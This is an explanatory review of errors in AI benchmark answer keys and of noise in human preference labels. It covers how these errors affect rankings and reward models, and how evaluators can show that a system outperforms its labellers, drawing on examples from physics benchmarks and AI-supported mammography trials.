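Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors increasingly use models to choose which items to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) analyses the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. Item response theory estimates each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, which makes it possible to flag items that able models get wrong more often than expected. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The researchers traced some of the errors to older benchmarks, whose wrong answers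 later benchmark builders had copied.

Many errors can remain even if only 3% of unflagged items are faulty. If an auditor flags 500 of 10,000 items, and 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the rest are faulty, the auditor will catch 405 faulty items and miss 285.

Brunello and colleagues asked language models to judge each formula and had people review only those the models doubted. On FOLIO, 90% of the formulas would be correct after people had reviewed fewer than 20% of them, compared with more than 76% without the models' guidance. The method saves work because Gemma 4 wrongly rejected only about 3% of correct formulas.

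The same approach can fail on other material. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge images, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. This method caught 68% of the wrong labels among ImageNet photographs that had passed a difficulty filter. On ImageNet-A, it caught only one of the 14 or so wrong labels that the human annotator had identified. Finding few wrong labels with AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has few.

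Agreement among models does not prove that the answer key is wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 medical exam questions that all twelve of their models got wrong according to the key. One refers to a figure that is missing from the dataset, and another has garbled text where the correct option should be. In a third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help first, but the key's answer is to check the pulse. Anyone can see the problems in the first two, but judging the third requires a clinician, and none had reviewed it. Checking only the questions where models disagree with the key also misses any errors that the models and the key share.

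### Deleting, correcting or accepting both answers

Once auditors find a wrong answer, they can delete the item, correct the answer, or accept both the old answer and the new one. The choice can affect which system scores higher.

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 of 100 items. One system answers 64 of the 80 sound items correctly. On the 20 faulty items, it gives the right answer 12 times, the key's wrong answer 5 times, and a different wrong answer 3 times. A second system answers 60 of the sound items and 17 of the faulty ones correctly, and never gives the key's wrong answer.

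| Scoring | System that repeats some errors | Independent system |
|---|---|---|
| Original key | 69% | 60% |
| Delete the faulty items | 80% | 75% |
| Correct the answers | 76% | 77% |
| Accept both answers | 81% | 77% |

Only correcting the wrong answers gives each system's true accuracy on the 100 items and puts the independent system ahead. Deleting the faulty items ignores how the systems did on them, and those items may differ in subject or difficulty from the rest. Accepting both the original and corrected answers rewards a system for repeating the benchmark's mistakes, although it is the right choice when both answers are defensible.

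ImageNet-Hard collects images that an earlier model could not classify, and about half come from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of that half had no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo accepted the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found as well as the original labels, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only the annotators' classes and left out images that contained none of ImageNet's classes. On the remaining images, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

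The gain nearly disappears under strict scoring because the model gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong but lost it for 13% of those originally marked right, where it had named an object that was not in the picture. An evaluator who accepted both answers would see only the gains and conclude that the original labels had lowered the model's score by 8 points.

The effect of deleting faulty items also depends on how many of them a system passed. A system that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified passes about 404 tasks. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, deleting them would raise its score to about 97%. If it passed 31 of them, its score would rise only to about 89%.

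Auditors cannot find a correct answer for some items. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 undecided questions as a separate group, with a note on the expertise needed to settle each one. Evaluators can therefore report scores with and without these questions.

### When corrections change the ranking

Correcting an answer key changes a system's score by the share of its answers newly marked right minus the share newly marked wrong. Two systems swap places if the one behind gains on the other by more than the gap between them. Errors that lower every system's score by about the same amount therefore don't change the order.

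Repairing HLE raised the models' scores by amounts that differed by less than 4 points, and it did not change their ranking. On ImageNet-Hard, strict correction moved models in the top ten by at most two places.

Correcting an answer key can also widen the gaps between systems. Gemma 4 led GPT-4o-mini by 2.5 points on the original FOLIO formulas (50.9% to 48.4%) and by 12.7 points on the corrected ones (74.2% to 61.5%). A wrong formula lowers a system's score only if the system would otherwise have got the item right, so the best system had the most to gain.

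Text-to-SQL rankings changed much more. Jin and Zhu took a random 100 examples from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8 changed from right to wrong. Twelve systems scored higher and four scored lower. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to joint first, while the original leader fell to seventh. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32.

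The systems' individual answers help explain the changes. In several examples, the annotators forgot the keyword DISTINCT, which stops a query from counting the same thing twice, and CHESS lost credit for including it. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, gained credit for omitting it in two of those examples. Its score fell from 56% to 52% after the corrections. Researchers commonly use this development set to improve their systems, so some systems may have learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

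Jin and Zhu also reworded some questions, so not every change came from fairer marking. Of the 26 CHESS answers that changed from wrong to right, 12 were on examples where only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of those the system's original query already matched the corrected one. The other 14 were on examples with a revised question or background information. With only 100 examples, each score also has a standard error of four to five points, so closely matched systems could rank differently in another sample.

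Correcting a benchmark's answers can also reverse conclusions unrelated to which model ranks first. Guo calculated effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on hard images exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. After the corrections to ImageNet-Hard, the effective robustness of 22 models trained on pairs of images and text rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points, so they looked robust instead of fragile. But AI judges had supplied many of those corrections. On the half of the benchmark with human corrections, effective robustness rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative.

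## How noisy are human preference labels, and what follows for reward models and rankings?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers often disagree about which is better. In published studies, they usually agree about 56% to 76% of the time, and coin tosses would give 50%. This much noise shrinks the gaps between systems in a ranking and limits how accurate a reward model can appear.

### From picks to scores

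To collect preference data, developers show a person a prompt with two answers and record which answer the person picks. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns the picks into scores. It gives each competitor i a score θᵢ and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded picks most probable.

Leaderboards compare AI models. On Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses comparisons between individual answers. A neural network called a reward model learns to score the answers people picked higher than the ones they rejected, and developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly.

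Leaderboards usually convert the scores to Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess:

gap in Elo points = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / loss rate)

A model that wins 80% of its votes against another is therefore 241 points ahead.

### What flipped picks do to a ranking

Suppose people pick the answer they like less on a random 20% of comparisons. A model with a true win rate of 80% then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of votes, and its lead shrinks from 241 Elo points to 131. Small leads shrink by about 40%, so a 52% win rate becomes 51.2% and a lead of 14 points becomes 8. Large leads shrink more, because no model can win more than 80% of votes at this flip rate. A model with a true win rate of 99% would lead by 234 points instead of 798.

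If two models meet directly, the better one still has the higher expected win rate. But because large gaps shrink more than small ones, flips can reverse a ranking when models face different opponents. Suppose model A beats B 80% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. Model D meets only C and beats it 95% of the time. The table shows how far A and D are ahead of C, in Elo points:

| Model | No flips | 20% of picks flipped |
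|---|---|---|
| A (compared through B) | 482 | 262 |
| D (compared directly) | 512 | 210 |

D is the better model, but A comes out ahead once people flip a fifth of their picks.

Flips also increase the number of votes a leaderboard needs. It takes about 2,500 votes to put a 52% win rate two standard errors above 50% without flips, and about 6,900 with them.

### How few votes can change the leader?

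A few votes can decide first place when the top models are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an old Chatbot Arena dataset, deleting 2 of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In those two votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

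Upsets like these influence a Bradley–Terry score most, because a vote's pull on the score is the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted win probability. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down with a force of 0.95, compared with an upward pull of 0.05 for a win.

Other leaderboards were less sensitive. Changing the leader took 18 of 10,501 votes on a web design leaderboard and 92 of 3,355 on MT-Bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions.

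These results mainly show that the top two competitors were nearly tied. They don't show that the votes were wrong. Huang and colleagues looked for the votes with the largest effect, and deleting two random votes would almost never matter. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team, although nobody disputes who won those games. Careless voting is a separate problem. They cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

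### How often do people agree?

The best-known agreement figures are several years old. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes 76% agreement on comparisons of summaries and 73% on comparisons of answers to general instructions. For HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic released in 2022, researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) quotes that figure and adds a newer one from 50 people who judged HH-RLHF pairs and agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

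Agreement was just as low in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time. People also sometimes change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot answers written with and without personal information about them. Three days later, they made the same choice 68% of the time.

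Noisy picks also put a ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy, which is 80% if people flip a random 20% of the picks in a test set. When the flip rate is unknown, the agreement rate A gives a range for this ceiling:

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 73% agreement, for example, people might split 84% to 16% on every pair, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. Or they might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the same model would be right only 73% of the time.

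| Task | Who was compared | Year | Agreement | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | People and the recorded picks | 2020 | 76% | 76–86% |
| General instructions | Different annotators | 2022 | 73% | 73–84% |
| HH-RLHF | Researchers and annotators | 2022 | 63% | 63–75% |
| HH-RLHF | New participants and the dataset's labels | 2026 | 56% | 56–67% |
| Persuasive arguments | Different people | 2026 | 56% | 56–67% |
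| Answers with and without personal information | The same people, three days apart | 2026 | 68% | 68–80% |

The ranges assume that the people compared are interchangeable and that each test pair is labeled with one person's pick. A test based on majority votes would have a higher ceiling.

How often annotators agree depends on the task. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed less when the answers were similar in quality, and they found that HH-RLHF contains many more closely matched pairs than UltraFeedback, which an AI model labelled. Clear criteria also improve agreement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared pairs of outputs using a set protocol and chose among four labels. All three agreed on 70 of 100 items, and their pairwise kappas were between 0.67 and 0.77.

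### Training on flipped picks

Reward models can learn a lot from noisy labels. Shen and colleagues flipped some of the training labels in four datasets and found that accuracy held up well until they had flipped 30% to 40% of them. Random flips move every preference towards an even split without changing which answer most people prefer, so a model with enough data can still identify that answer.

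One exception was a reward model that kept only 79% of its best accuracy when 30% of HH-RLHF labels were flipped. If its best accuracy was 70%, that would leave it at 55%, close to chance.

Flipping labels also made reward models less confident, which accuracy does not measure. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. This improved calibration in one case, because the reward model had been overconfident. On UltraFeedback, expected calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when the researchers flipped 30% of labels.

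Wu measured the same effect through the reward margin, the difference between the scores of the picked and rejected answers. On HH-RLHF, flipping 10% of labels lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Its average margin halved when 16% of labels were flipped, and a larger model's halved at 33%. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that small margins halve at about 25%. A smaller margin matters in RLHF because developers weigh the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

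Which pairs are flipped also matters. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the small model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the pairs with the largest margins. Real errors may well be concentrated on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 59% of their slight preferences and 74% of their strong ones, though with 75 repeats this difference could be due to chance.

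### Faulty labels in tests of reward models

Developers test reward models on benchmarks of answer pairs, and some of these benchmarks have wrong labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel looked for them in the answers of 114 models. They described each item with a curve:

P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the curve changes with ability. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, and the ceiling d is the chance that a very strong one does.

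Stronger models match the label more often on a sound item, so d is close to 1, and less often on a mislabelled one. The detector first estimates the models' abilities from items on which stronger models do better. It then fits each item's curve with d fixed at 1 and again with d fixed at 0, and flags the item if the second curve fits better. For example, if weak models match a label half the time and the strongest almost never do, only a curve with d at 0 can fit the decline.

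The detector flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of these, 81% were judged mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But GPT-5.4 made most of those judgments, after reading other models' arguments for and against each label, and it was also one of the 114 models on the panel. Removing it from the panel barely changed the ranking of suspect items, but it could still share mistakes with the other strong models. Land and Bikel's manual review of the most suspect items is better evidence. They found that GPT-5.4 had sometimes upheld a label they considered subjective.

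A hard question can also look mislabelled. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer, the strong models will match the label less often than the weak ones, even though the label is correct. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to relabel it.

Many of the faults were in RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer style to substance. Its hard chat items pair a short, correct answer with a long, formatted answer that contains a planted error. The detector flagged 32% of these items, often because the short answer was too short to be useful. In one, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer labeled better only restates the task in a sentence, while the one labeled worse contains a working program. A reward model that prefers the program is marked wrong, as if it had chosen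 the answer for its formatting. In an easy chat item, the user asks for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, but the preferred answer is in Brainfuck, a different language.

The detector can't assess items on which every model gives the same answer. Every general-purpose model disagreed with the label on 27 items. Land and Bikel checked these items by hand and found that each label was wrong or debatable.

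One of the six reward models in the audit, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with suspect labels on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It may have trained on the benchmark items or data derived from them, its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks, or it may just share the labellers' habits. Its training data are not public, so outsiders can't check. An advantage of 40 points on 5% of a benchmark's items would add about 2 points to the overall score.

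### Are 39% of HH-RLHF labels wrong?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher error estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, on five datasets. It flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600).

Cleanlab compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags the label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one. This method can't distinguish labeling errors from differences in taste. If 70% of people prefer one kind of answer, a good classifier learns to predict it, and the other 30%'s choices look like errors even if everyone chose carefully. The predictions of a classifier that had learned nothing would also differ from about half the labels, so a high estimated error rate may just mean that the labels are hard to predict.

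The way the researchers prepared the data may have made prediction harder. Their method scores one answer at a time, but HH-RLHF records only which of two answers a person preferred. The HH-RLHF training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples the researchers used, so they appear to have split each pair into a "good" answer and a "bad" one. The better of two poor answers would then be labeled good, while a sensible classifier would label it bad.

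Results for the other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 48% of SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but only 1% to 6% of three datasets with separate ratings for each answer. Low figures can also mislead, because a classifier can learn systematic errors instead of flagging them. Wu mentions that correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. Cleanlab flagged 6% of that dataset, although Pan and colleagues may have used a corrected version.

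If 39% of HH-RLHF picks were random errors, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the picks on average. Wu's small model scored above 61% even with 30% of its training labels flipped. So either fewer than 39% of the labels are wrong or the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. The 39% is best read as the share of labels that one classifier could not explain.

Using several reward models does not solve the problem of mistaking minority preferences for errors. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sorts pairs into incorrect, ambiguous and strong preferences using the average score difference across ten reward models. But if all ten have learned the majority's preferences, the average will still mark a minority preference as incorrect.

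### What do the labels measure?

Whether a minority pick is an error depends on what the picks are supposed to measure. Standard reward models are trained as if each pick were a noisy sign of one shared preference. Researchers who study human label variation treat many disagreements as real differences between people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some people have no settled preference and make up an answer on the spot.

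Having people label the same items again can help test these accounts, because improvised answers, like slips, should vary from one sitting to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with their own earlier picks 68% of the time, which is direct evidence that picks vary. Slips alone would explain that figure if people slipped on 20% of picks, the rate used in the ranking example. But the sample was small, and a change from a preference to "about the same" counted as a mismatch.

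Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts differed only in wording, the same person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator rated one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another version 0.

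These results show that ratings are unstable, but not why. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary slips. For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of 44 inconsistent cases as answers with no real preference behind them. They chose only cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% can't be used to estimate how common such answers are overall. The classification also relied on judging whether the content gave people any basis for a preference.

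Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing those annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency may bias the labels, but the scale may explain part of the difference in ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also change some close verdicts. Whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves reward models is untested, as the researchers acknowledge.

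Wu tested whether people notice when someone changes their pick. Participants chose the better of two answers and were asked to justify the choice on a later page. In 200 cases, that page presented the rejected answer as their pick, and participants didn't report 91% of these swaps. Many then praised the answer they had rejected. This is good evidence that written justifications can't confirm a pick, but weaker evidence that the picks were arbitrary, because participants could no longer see both answers and may have forgotten which one they chose. Some also noticed without objecting, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

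Preferences might also drift during annotation work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distressing material could change which answers people reward. They present this as a hypothesis and include a plan for testing it. The existing evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from comparing answers. If the hypothesis is right, collecting more labels would not remove the bias. Suppose annotators split evenly between a reassuring answer and a blunt one when rested, but 70% pick the reassuring one when distressed. If half the picks come from distressed annotators, the reassuring answer wins 60% of the time however many picks the developers collect, which looks like a real lead of 70 Elo points.

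Even if annotators' picks were perfectly stable, developers would still have to decide whose preferences should count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: applying the developers' own standards to new cases, providing evidence about facts, and deciding on behalf of the public how a system should behave. High agreement is a sensible quality check for the first two roles but a poor one for the third, because a representative group should disagree wherever the public does. An agreement rate of 63% could then accurately reflect public opinion, and removing annotators for disagreeing would make the data less representative.

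## How can a system be shown to be better than its labellers?

A system that is better than its labellers has to disagree with some of their labels, so the evaluator needs another way to find out who was right. A high score against the labels can't show that the system is better, because even a system with a perfect score is only as accurate as the labels.

Suppose that labels are wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and a system is wrong on 1%, with independent errors. They disagree on 5.9% of the questions, and the label is wrong in 84% of those disagreements. An evaluator who trusts the labels counts every disagreement as the system's mistake and reports an accuracy of 94.1%.

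Improving a system can even lower its score. Suppose the labels are wrong on 6 of 100 items, and a system is wrong on 4, including 3 of those 6. It scores 96% against the labels. If a new version gets those 3 right and changes nothing else, its true accuracy rises from 96% to 99%, but its score falls to 93%.

A score on its own also can't show whether the system or the labels are more accurate. If the labels are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a score of 90% could come from a perfect system or from one that is right on 80% and repeats every label error.

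### Outcomes that do not depend on the judges

One solution is to score both the system and the people against something that neither determined. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

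In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Screening found 80.5% of these cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. If the evaluators had used the standard double reading as the reference label, its sensitivity would have been 100% by definition, and AI support could not have beaten it.

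The trial tested radiologists using AI, not the AI alone, and tests of the two can give different results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4, a much older model, and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

Evidence on whether AI alone reads mammograms better than human readers is mixed. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI system had higher sensitivity than the first reader, the second reader and their joint decision. It detected about 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women than the first reader did, and recalled about 10 more women for further tests. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers set the AI's threshold to give the same specificity as the first reader. Their sensitivities were then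 almost the same, at 68.3% for the AI and 68.6% for the reader.

### What outcomes still miss

People's decisions affect which outcomes are observed. When researchers run an AI system on old mammograms, a woman whom only the AI flags never had a biopsy, so any cancer she had counts only if it was diagnosed later. In the Norwegian data, the AI gave its highest score to 122 of 305 interval cancers. Scoring the AI against the original screening decisions would count those as 122 false alarms. But the AI also gave its highest score to about 9% of the examinations with no cancer diagnosis, and nobody knows how many of those women had a cancer that everyone missed.

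The source of the outcomes can also affect how much a system seems to improve. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one product. The newer version was better at finding the cancers that radiologists already find, but not the ones they miss. It gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, while the figure for interval cancers barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

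Some outcomes also depend on information that the image doesn't contain. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They classed 17% as missed cancers and 41% as correctly read, because those images showed no sign of cancer. A perfect reader would therefore still have a sensitivity below 100%.

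Outcomes can also include things that don't matter to the patient. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, and finding them (overdiagnosis) raises sensitivity without helping anyone. According to Sánchez's review, screening in the Swedish trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of 7.95 and 6.76, although random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest are cancers that had not been detected in the comparison group by the end of follow-up, and some of them might never have been.

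Even if all 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 were harmless and AI did nothing to prevent interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76) = 78%. The interval cancer rate is a better test than sensitivity because detecting harmless cancers doesn't lower it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* sees the extra cancers as a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The gain in sensitivity was also limited to invasive cancers, which are more likely to be dangerous than those still confined to where they began. This makes large-scale overdiagnosis less likely, but Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. Later screening rounds could help settle the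 question, since women whose cancers were found early should have fewer left to find. A larger study has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

A stronger test can give an answer without years of waiting. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of MRI scans for women whose mammograms were clear but whom AI rated as high risk. The women who were scanned had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who were not. But an evaluator who scanned only the women the AI flagged would not find any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists had missed.

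### Rechecking only the disputed items

Evaluators often have experts recheck the items on which the system and the label disagree. This is efficient, and it can show that the experts were wrong the first time. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished calculations collected from theoretical physicists. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the physicists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

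This is strong evidence about those problems, because the people who wrote the solutions accepted the corrections and the answers are hard to guess. It is weaker evidence about the problems on which Astra and the original solution agreed. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so both answers could contain the same mistake.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, and the benchmarks' graders rejected 250 of its answers. Physics PhD students reviewed the rejected answers, but nobody reviewed the 252 accepted ones. The students attributed 143 of the rejections to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to grader errors and only 12 to errors by the model. In one case, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which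 is the same quantity.

In discrepant analysis, also called discrepancy analysis, medical researchers compare a new test with an imperfect reference and give a further test only to patients on whom the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that statisticians generally advise against it because its estimates are biased. Researchers still use versions of it. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19*, for example, added antibody tests and medical records to the reference for patients with conflicting results, and also used a separate statistical adjustment.

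The bias follows from the earlier formula for the score on a yes-or-no task, a − e + 2b, where a is the system's true accuracy, e the share of wrong labels and b the share of items on which the system and the label are both wrong. If experts recheck every disagreement and are always right, the system gets credit for every item except those on which it alone was wrong, so:

score after rechecking = a + b

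The score rises by e − b, which can't be negative because the shared errors (b) are only some of the label errors (e). The new score is too high by b, because nobody checked the items that both the system and the labellers got wrong. The system could lose credit only if an expert examined an answer already marked right.

Suppose two systems are each right on 94 of 100 items, and 10 of the labels are wrong. System A repeats 4 of the label errors, and system B repeats none.

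| System | Original score | After rechecking A's disputes | After rechecking both systems' disputes | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| B | 84% | 90% | 94% | 94% |

Rechecking only A's disputes moves A's score further from the truth and leaves A 8 points ahead of an equally good system. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* gave a similar result for medical tests. The estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. Rechecking both systems' disputes solves the problem here because B disagrees with every wrong label. With more systems, a label error stays hidden only if all of them repeat it, so it helps to include systems that work in different ways.

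Deleting faulty items after such a review has a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were accepted on 104 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, or 51%. The reviewers found 86 of the other 98 questions faulty, and deleting those raises the share to 90% for the same answers. In separate runs, the model averaged 78.7% on the remaining questions, compared with 47.3% on the full set.

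Selection doesn't explain all the improvement Ansari and colleagues found. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, experts reviewed every problem regardless of the model's answer. They found faults in 30 and repaired all but one of those, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Revising a benchmark based on one system's disputes can bias later evaluations. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) revised a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long documents, changing 106 entries. One answer key gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returns as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the correct answer was −60.3%. Zhang found the errors by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for. Zhang describes such errors as "invisible to a weak system", because a weak system fails the question anyway. Zhang also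 acknowledges that the benchmark's overall error rate is unknown, since nobody has audited a random sample.

### Blind review of a random sample

Disputes alone can show which side is more accurate. Where the system and the label agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these items add the same amount to each side's accuracy. Therefore:

system's accuracy − labels' accuracy = share on which only the system is right − share on which only the label is right

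To measure a system's accuracy, the evaluator also has to check some of the items where the system and the labels agree. Suppose they agree on 440 of 500 yes-or-no items. Experts recheck the 60 disputes and find the system right on 45 and the label right on 15. The system is ahead by 30/500 = 6 points, and its score after rechecking is 485/500 = 97%, counting all 440 agreements as correct.

The experts then review a random 110 of the 440 agreements and find 5 wrong answers, which suggests about 20 among all 440. The system's accuracy is therefore about 465/500 = 93%, and the labels' is about 435/500 = 87%. With only 5 errors found, the 95% interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 88% to 96%. The 6-point lead stays the same across this range, because shared errors lower both accuracies equally.

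The review should be blind, meaning the experts don't know which answer came from the system or whether an item is disputed. Experts who see only disputed items have reason to expect faulty labels, so the review should also include items where the system and the label agree. The PhD students who reviewed the 250 rejected answers saw the model's response, the answer key and an AI-written preliminary review, any of which could have influenced them. The experts for CMT-Benchmark were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, which offers some protection against being influenced by it.

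The experts also need better information than the original labellers, such as more time, more specialized knowledge or a stronger test. Otherwise they may repeat the labellers' mistakes and agree with the label on the items where the system is better.

### Proofs and consistency checks

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Judges can therefore confirm that a system is right on a problem they could not solve themselves.

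In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean extend this to long arguments. The program verifies that every step follows from the ones before it, so the result doesn't depend on whether an expert finds the proof convincing. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released the solution in September 2026 with a formal proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

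Automated checks can also catch errors in human labels. While revising the document benchmark, Zhang considered accepting "none" as an answer to some questions. One question asked for two more companies with a phone number, and two rounds of review had treated it as having no answer. An automated check found one such company, so "none" would have been wrong.

For most tasks, an evaluator can't fully prove that an answer is correct but can still look for contradictions. One of the physics questions asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars. A cosine is never more than 1, so the answer can't be negative. The original key gave −√2, and the model gave 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The check proves that the key was wrong, but any positive number would have passed it, so a reviewer still had to work through the solution to confirm the model's answer.

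Disagreement between judges also sets a minimum on their errors. Two students reviewed 196 of the rejected physics answers and classified 56 of them differently. If each case has one correct classification, at least one student was wrong each time, so at least 56 of their 392 judgments (14%) were mistakes. There may have been more, because both students could have agreed on a wrong classification. Consistency checks can therefore show that labellers are unreliable, but not that a system is better.

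### When nobody can verify the answer

On questions of opinion, such as whether a comment is abusive, the best available reference is usually a larger group of people. A system can do better than a small panel if its probabilities are closer to the larger group's vote shares. If 70% of the larger group call a comment abusive, a panel of five will typically miss that share by about 20 points, so the system has to miss by less.

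For questions with a right answer that no expert can check, the evaluator can at least report a range of possible scores. Zhang left about 95 disputed questions unchanged, nearly 9% of the 1,071 in the revised benchmark, because it was impossible to prove the answer key wrong. If a system disagrees with the key on all of them, its score could be anywhere from accurate to almost 9 points too low.

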